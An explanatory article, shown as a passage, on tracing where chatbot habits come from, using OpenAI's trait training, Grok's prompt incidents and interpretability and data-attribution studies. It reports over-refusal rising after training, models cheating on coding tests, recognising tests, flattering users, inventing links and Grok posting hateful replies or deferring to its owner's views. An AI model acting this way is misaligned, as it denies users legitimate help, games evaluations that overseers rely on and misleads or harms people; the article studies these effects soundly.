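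The team then compared two models trained with the same amount of computing power. One went through OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning. For the other, the team replaced 5% of the standard data with the new conversations and rewarded responses that showed the traits. On further conversations of the same type, the first model scored 0.41 on average and the second 0.61.

The training also affected behaviour elsewhere. The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 tests that the team had not built for the experiment, which covered subjects such as deception, cheating and health. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant. The model did better on 14 of the 16 tests based on real use of OpenAI's products, but the average gain on those was only 3.6 points.

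The team next limited the 5% to conversations about health. The resulting model did better than the standard one on 17 of 19 tests outside health. One of these used programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, and its score for honest behaviour rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Another model, trained on the traits without any conversations about health or science, improved on health tests. Overlap between training and test topics therefore can't explain the results.

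To separate the effect of the conversations from that of the reward, the team also trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the original version improved on seven. The result suggests that a company can't turn a document into behaviour just by having the model practise on the right situations if the reward is for something else. The original reward also appears to have worked better than having a model read about good conduct. In OpenAI's earlier experiment with stories about well-behaved AIs, the effects mostly did not carry over to the broader tests.

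One drawback of the training was that refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in ordinary conversations and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests. Refusals don't account for all the gains, because the new model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the team compared only questions that both models had answered. The new model's manner also changed. When one user described itchy eyes every spring and wanted a definite diagnosis with no list of possibilities, the standard model named hay fever. The new one also said hay fever was most likely but added that it couldn't diagnose the user for certain online. Developers' documents differ on whether such a caveat is honest or unnecessary.

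These results are hard to sort into specified behaviour and side effects. The version trained only on health was never rewarded for honest programming, yet OpenAI was hoping for this kind of spread. The extra refusals in everyday chat are a more ordinary side effect. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may share deeper features with the 15 traits, and that the model may partly have learned to recognise a test. The team also scored models from Anthropic, Google and xAI on the traits, but ran the training experiments only on OpenAI's models, so it isn't clear how large the training's effect would be on other companies' models.

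### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Companies can also change an assistant's tone without retraining it. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational with what it called a "Personality System Prompt Update". In February, it announced another change to the model's tone, this time in both ChatGPT and the API, which other businesses use to access the model. OpenAI doesn't explain how it made the second change. In both cases, users could not have told from the new tone alone whether OpenAI had changed the system prompt or the weights.

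xAI's Grok gave two more dramatic examples in 2025. On 14 May, the version of Grok that replies to posts on X started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa under posts about other things, including a question about how often HBO had changed its name. xAI's explanation, the next day, was that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI didn't name the person or publish the wording.

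The explanation accounts for why Grok kept raising the subject in unrelated conversations. The instruction was there in every conversation, so a model that took it too literally would apply it even to a question about television. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks on who could change them and monitor the bot around the clock. OpenAI has publicly promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT.

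On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed an update from late the previous evening that had accidentally restored old instructions. The company removed and varied parts of the instructions to find the cause, and identified three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. These instructions led Grok to join in when a thread was full of hateful posts.

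None of the three passages mentions Hitler or tells the model to express hatred. In May, someone had instructed the model to deliver a particular message, whereas the July instructions described how it should respond, and the content came from the thread and the model. Instructions can therefore produce behaviour that is as unintended as a side effect of training.

According to xAI, the July update was active for about 16 hours. The company turned off the bot's replies on X that afternoon, then deleted the old instructions and reorganised the software that had brought them back. It didn't need to retrain the model, because the instructions had never changed the weights. OpenAI, by contrast, had to replace the flattering GPT-4o with an earlier model, and the line it added to Codex's prompt suppressed the goblins without removing the model's tendency to mention them.

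### Why the same instruction can have different effects

xAI stressed that the cause of the July episode was independent of the language model behind Grok. This is true of what changed that night, but the model's training still affected how it carried out the instructions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an instruction to match the tone of a thread multiplies the odds of a hateful reply by 100. A model that would otherwise write one such reply in 10,000 would then write about one in 100. If training has made hateful replies much rarer, at one in 100 million, the same instruction raises the rate to only one in a million. Removing the instruction would stop the problem in the first model, and an outsider would be right to attribute the behaviour to the instruction. Users of the second model might never have noticed a problem, even with the instruction in place.

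Training can also change how strongly a model responds to an instruction. Jagadeesh and colleagues put different instructions before the questions in five health tests. The table gives the average scores, where higher is better.

| Instruction | Standard training | Training on good traits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Give careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |
| Give poor medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
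| Give forbidden mental-health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |

Both models' scores rose by about 0.09 when they were told to be careful. When they were told to give poor medical guidance, the standard model's score fell by 0.25 and the other model's by 0.12. Training had made the other model harder to steer towards harm without making it harder to steer in general, though the bad prompt still worsened its answers.

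Developers write down which instructions a model should accept. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranks its own fixed rules first, followed by its system messages, instructions from businesses that build on the model, and instructions from users. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to override the guideline against swearing. Only an explicit instruction can change the default of truthfulness.

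Anthropic lets a business present Claude under another name, such as "Aria from TechCorp", and restrict what it talks about, but the business can't have it claim to be human when a user sincerely asks whether it is an AI. If Aria declines to discuss a competitor's product, it is following the business's system prompt, which works because Anthropic trained Claude to accept that kind of instruction. If Aria admits to being an AI despite an instruction to deny it, Anthropic's rule has taken priority over the prompt.

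A personality set only by a prompt is also less stable than one learned in training. In the open version of character training, the researchers gave models a persona through either a prompt or fine-tuning, then told them to break character. According to Lambert, the prompted personas broke easily, while the fine-tuned models kept showing their persona's traits.

A prompt can even trigger a behaviour that it doesn't mention. In mid-July 2025, xAI reported a separate problem with Grok 4, its newest model. When users asked what it thought about a subject, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion. But having identified itself as Grok 4, made by xAI, it searched for what the company or Elon Musk had said and aligned its answer with that. xAI did not report any instruction to look up Musk's views, and it changed the prompt to stop the searches. A few words identifying the model may have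 been enough to trigger the searches, because training had produced a model that inferred its opinions from its owner's.

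## Tests for finding where an output came from

xAI found the cause of Grok's "MechaHitler" replies by removing instructions one at a time. People who see only an assistant's answers have less to work with, but they can still run some tests. The offer that ends many ChatGPT replies makes a good trial case. A gardener asks about watering tomatoes at noon, gets an answer, and then reads "If you want, I can make you a watering schedule."

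Some of these offers are closer to teasers. MediaCat UK quotes one from Reddit in which ChatGPT offers to "reveal the one life changing hack you might have missed", and writes that such endings are meant to increase engagement. If so, they are specified behaviour. They could also come from the many human emails that end with an offer, from raters who like answers that promise more, or from a system prompt.

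### Reading what the developer has published

A published rule that matches a habit suggests, but doesn't prove, that the company specified the habit. The absence of a rule is weak evidence that it didn't. A rule against the habit is stronger evidence, because a company is unlikely to train for something it tells its models to avoid.

On 16 March 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". By then, the company evidently saw teasers as a fault, but it may still want plain offers of help. *GPT-5.3 Instant*, OpenAI's announcement of the model 13 days earlier, shows an answer about long-distance archery that ends by asking for details and adding "I can build a detailed trajectory model." APH Networks' *ChatGPT just got a little less chatty* attributes this answer to the new model, so OpenAI was presenting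 it as an improvement.

OpenAI has also denied the motive that MediaCat UK suggests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it doesn't want ChatGPT to become a social media time sink*, the company was redesigning ChatGPT to help people solve problems rather than to maximise engagement or clicks. OpenAI has an interest in saying this, but MediaCat UK inferred the motive from the likely effect, and the flattering GPT-4o showed that rewarding a model for users' approval can produce such an effect without anyone planning it.

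### Changing the system prompt

Anyone with API access to a model can test whether a system prompt causes a behaviour by asking the same questions with and without the prompt. If the behaviour remains without it, that prompt didn't cause it.

The test needs enough answers to rule out chance. Suppose offers end a share p of n answers without the prompt and a share q of n answers with it. The standard error of the difference, which is its typical random variation, is

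√((p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n)

If the shares are 60% and 50%, with 100 answers of each kind, the standard error of the difference is 7 percentage points, so the 10-point difference could easily be chance. With 1,000 answers of each kind, the standard error is 2.2 points.

Removing the prompt may also make a habit more common, because the prompt was suppressing it. The ban on goblins in OpenAI's published instructions for Codex, which Willison quotes, is an example. Sometimes the prompt and the training both contribute. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the flattering GPT-4o update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI changed the message within days, but it also went back to the earlier model.

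In August 2025, a text alleged to be GPT-5's system prompt appeared online. Dataconomy's *Reddit post claims GPT-5 system prompt leak* (2025) lists phrases the text prohibited, including "would you like me to" and "if you want, I can". TechBriefly's *GPT-5 system prompt leak reveals new rules* (2025) adds that the text required the model to ask any necessary clarifying question at the start of its reply and to take obvious next steps without asking.

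If the text is genuine, OpenAI was trying to stop the offers seven months before its release note, and ChatGPT made them despite its instructions. But nobody has proved it is genuine. Users of the forum Hacker News questioned whether others could reproduce it and suggested it might be a decoy. An outsider could put the same ban into an API prompt and count the offers. This would show how well such an instruction works, but not whether OpenAI uses it.

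### Comparing companies' models, and asking the model itself

If only one company's assistant has a habit, the cause is probably that company's training or prompts. If every assistant has it, the cause could be pretraining text, raters with similar tastes, or models being trained on one another's answers. Any of these could be the reason if Claude and Gemini were found to make the same offers.

Comparisons can also measure something other than what they seem to. *Where do LLM values come from*, a study posted on LessWrong, re-examined a test that ranks 265 values by how models answer 43,960 questions. For many of the 12 leading models in the test, the ranking largely reflected how willing the model was to refuse requests, so an apparent difference in values may mainly be a difference in how often models refuse. Claude models scored high on values that often call for refusal, such as respect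 for intellectual property, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored low on them.

Comparing successive versions of ChatGPT may also fail to show what caused a difference, because OpenAI often combines many changes in one update. A drop in offers after 16 March would confirm the release note but wouldn't show which change caused the drop.

The easiest test is to ask ChatGPT why it makes the offers, but its explanation would be weak evidence. A model has no record of its training to consult, and it generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text. DeepSeek's models, for example, named the wrong company as their developer. Asking can reveal text that a model has learned, as when Claude Opus 4.5 recited a description of its values, but a model could make up a plausible reason for a habit on the spot.

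### Sampling base models and comparing checkpoints

Researchers with access to a base model can give it the start of a chat and count how often it ends the assistant's reply with an offer of more help. If it does so as often as the finished assistant, the habit probably came from the base model, and if it does so less often, post-training made the habit more common. A count of zero may only mean that the prompt didn't look enough like a chat. A high count is ambiguous too, because newer base models were trained on text that includes earlier chatbots' answers.

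Comparing checkpoints can narrow the cause of an output to one stage of training. *Where do LLM values come from* ran the values test on Olmo 3 7B at five points in its training. The values changed most during the SFT for the Instruct version and during DPO. They changed least during reinforcement learning, perhaps because that stage rewarded only answers that a program could check. SFT made the model more cautious, and DPO then made it less cautious. Comparing only the base and finished models would have hidden much of this.

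A comparison can also miss a change if it uses the wrong prompts. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes an example. OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests both before and after DPO, but when the requests included an instruction about length or format, the model complied much more often after DPO. A test that used only the plain requests would have found no change.

### Reading a habit from internal activity

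With the weights from before and after a training stage, researchers can also compare activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) did this for 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens:

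d = average of (activation after − activation before)

They then added a multiple of d to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. One model had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences, as in the owl experiment. When they added d and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

An AI agent that saw the results of this analysis was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. This is further evidence that questioning a model is a poor way to find out how it was trained.

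The traces may have been unusually clear because the models had trained on little else. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of them. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested more broadly how much such results depend on how researchers make their test models. They gave each small model one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

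One technique they tested was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table shows how often it led an AI investigator to the right quirk.

| How the test model learned the quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of the methods | 41.1% |
| Quirk built into the model's original DPO stage | 10.8% |
| Imitating a directly trained model, average | 16.3% |
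| Imitating a model that learned the quirk in extra DPO | 6.0% |

Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data did not reliably hide the quirks. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to identify in two and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four.

These models had only about a billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones. But commercial assistants acquire their habits during a long pipeline, often by imitating other models, which makes them more like the difficult cases in the table. A trace of a habit in their activations would still be a useful lead, but researchers could conclude little from not finding one, especially if they had no earlier version of the model to compare, since the techniques generally worked better with that comparison.

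### Tracing a habit to training examples

The simplest way to trace an output is to search the training data for its words, as OpenAI did with "goblin". Finding many answers that end with "If you want, I can" would show that the model could have learned the phrase there, but not that it did. A search that finds nothing doesn't rule out the training data as the source either. Gemini's doubts about the date persisted even after every prompt that mentioned a date was removed.

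Goodfire's method looks for training examples that push a model in the same direction as the habit, even if they share no words with it. For OLMo 2's new willingness to comply, the team calculated two kinds of difference:

change in behaviour = a(answer after DPO) − a(answer before DPO)

push from a training pair = a(preferred answer) − a(rejected answer)

Here a is the average activation that an answer produces in the model before DPO. The team averaged the change in behaviour over 150 prompts, then ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the direction of each pair's push matched that average change. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

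The team then changed the data and repeated DPO from the same SFT checkpoint.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote it | 84% |

This evidence is strong only because of the retraining, since every ranking has a top entry, whether or not it caused anything. *Where do LLM values come from* used the same method to investigate why Olmo 3 had begun to validate users' psychotic beliefs after DPO. The highest-ranked pair favoured answering and the lowest-ranked favoured refusing. The ranking could not show why the pairs that favoured refusing had failed to prevent this behaviour.

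Swapping the answers worked better than deleting the pairs, as the experiments on Gemini suggested it would, but it slightly lowered the model's mathematics score. Deleting pairs doesn't work for every habit, as Blank and colleagues found with Olmo's sycophancy.

### Predicting habits from preference data

A developer can also look for unwanted habits before training. *Anatomy of Post-Training*, also from Goodfire, examines the 259,922 pairs in Dolci, the public preference data for Olmo 3. Bhalla and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's SFT data. They then ran the model on the preference pairs and interpreted its activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a small number of active features. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as an apology or a religious subject.

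The team grouped features that tend to occur together into concepts, and grouped pairs whose answers cover similar material. For each concept, a pair counts as +1 if the concept appears only in the preferred answer, −1 if it appears only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. (For a concept with several features, the team averages their values.) The score for a concept in a group of pairs is

score = average inside the group − average outside it

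Suppose that in 30% of the pairs about physics, only the preferred answer praises the user, and in 10%, only the rejected answer does. The average for these pairs is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. If the figures for all other pairs are 12% and 10%, their average is 0.02, and the score is 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18. The score subtracts the average for other pairs because preferred answers tend to be longer and so contain more of almost everything.

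The predictions closely matched the changes DPO made to the model, with an R² of 0.9 across concepts, where 1 would be a perfect fit. A variant that started from particular kinds of prompt had an R² of 0.58, partly because many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. The team measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself, so the figures don't show how well the method predicts answers to unfamiliar questions. Goodfire sells a product based on this research.

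The search turned up several habits that the dataset's makers probably didn't want:

- Many preferred answers complied with harmful requests, often ones framed as fiction. After DPO, the models refused fewer harmful requests than before it.
- The model added more web links when users asked for help with sensitive problems, and nearly all the links the team checked were invented.
- It praised users who proposed nonsensical physics, although its sycophancy on general tests hardly changed.
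- It got better at recognising which benchmark a question came from.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a cluster of requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The preferred answers contained the scene and the rejected ones were refusals, so the trained model wrote such stories enthusiastically, which nobody would have thought to test for. Ai2 (2026), the institute that built Dolci, points out that the work depended on public data, checkpoints and training recipes.

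### Planting traits and suppressing them

Bhalla and colleagues checked their methods against a known cause by planting five traits in separate versions of the data: mentioning goblins, cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and avoiding a position on contested questions. For each trait, they altered about 5% of the data, or about 87,000 SFT answers and 13,680 preference pairs that favoured the trait.

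The goblin model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to standard test questions, though most of the questions had nothing to do with goblins. Going from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19, so a small part of the data can have a large effect on the model.

The team then repeated DPO with four ways of suppressing the trait. For overconfidence, they work like this:

- Token filtering leaves the words that express overconfidence out of the training.
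- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to be overconfident during training and removes it afterwards. The instruction already accounts for the tone of the preferred answers, so the model has less reason to adopt that tone by default.
- Activation steering has the same purpose, but adds the trait directly to the model's activations during training.
- Reward shaping subtracts a penalty for the trait from the reward.

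The last method uses the formula

new reward = r − λs

where s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait and λ sets the size of the penalty. Shapira and colleagues' correction for sycophancy has the same form. In the tomato example, 40% of answers were confident before training, confident answers had a reward advantage of 0.2, and β was 0.1. If s is 1 for a confident answer and 0 for a hedged one, the penalty has these effects:

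| λ | Remaining advantage | Confident answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 40% |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 20% |

Reward shaping can therefore reverse a habit as well as prevent it from growing. Deleting data only takes away the push towards the habit.

In the experiment, all four methods could reduce the planted traits substantially. Token filtering was less reliable for traits spread over a whole answer, such as formality, than for goblins, which depend on particular words. The detector used for the penalties scored 1.00 for goblins and 0.96 or 0.97 for the other planted traits, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. But GPT-4.1 mini wrote both the planted answers and the examples used to build the detector, which probably made the traits easier to detect than natural ones.

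Habits that models learned from Dolci alone were harder to suppress. When the team targeted one kind of formatting, such as bold text, other kinds often became rarer too. Reward shaping was the most consistent way to restore refusals of harmful requests in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, while inoculation prompting gave no consistent benefit. Of four rarer habits, including the praise for bad physics, only the invention of links fell by a statistically significant amount.

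The model produced more questionable fan fiction even after researchers had filtered examples of it out of the preference data. They then found a much larger cluster of such stories in the SFT data. Auditing only the preference pairs would have missed this likely source of the behavior.

### How far an outsider can get with the closing offer

An outsider could run the API test to find out whether ChatGPT's models still make offers without a system prompt. If they do, the habit comes from training. OpenAI's release note makes it unlikely that the company specified the teasers, but it may well have specified plain offers. An outsider can't check whether the base model already made offers as often, because OpenAI hasn't released ChatGPT's base models or its training checkpoints.

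The best substitute is to study an open model. Anyone can count closing offers at each of Olmo 3's checkpoints and check whether Dolci's preferred answers contain more of them than the rejected ones. They can also delete the offer from a set of answers and see whether a public reward model's scores fall. If all these tests showed that preference training favours offers, it would be a plausible but unproven cause in ChatGPT too. For now, the teasers are most likely a side effect of post-training, since an answer that promises more may please raters and OpenAI has tried to make the teasers rarer.

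OpenAI could audit its own rewards, as it did for goblins. If the rewards score answers higher for ending in an offer, it could train two copies of a checkpoint, one with that preference in the rewards and one without, and compare how often each copy's answers end in an offer.

Telling whether a behaviour was specified or is a side effect requires evidence of what people decided, such as a published rule, instructions to raters or internal messages. No experiment on the model can show this, because the same reward has the same effect whether or not anyone intended that effect. The table shows what each test would typically find for a habit with a single origin.

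| Test | Inherited | Specified | Side effect of post-training | Instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the developer's documents | Usually no rule | Often a matching rule | No rule, or a rule against it | Sometimes a published prompt |
| Remove the system prompt | Habit stays | Habit stays | Habit stays | Habit disappears |
| Compare companies' models | Often shared | Often differs | Differs, unless models or raters' tastes overlap | Differs between apps that use the same model |
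| Ask the model | Unreliable | May recite a document it trained on | Unreliable | May repeat the prompt |
| Sample the base model | About as common | Usually rarer | Usually rarer | Rare without the instruction |
| Compare checkpoints | Little lasting change | Changes at the stage that trains it | Changes at the stage that causes it | Little change without the instruction |
| Compare internal activity | Little related change | May show the trained trait | May show a trait nobody planned | No change in the weights to find |
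| Trace to training data | Pretraining text | Examples made for the purpose | Examples made for another purpose | The cause is in the prompt |
| Audit the rewards | No strong preference | A deliberate preference | Often an accidental preference | No preference needed |
| Retrain with altered data | Survives removal of suspect post-training data | Weakens without its examples or reward | Weakens without its accidental cause | Still depends on the prompt |
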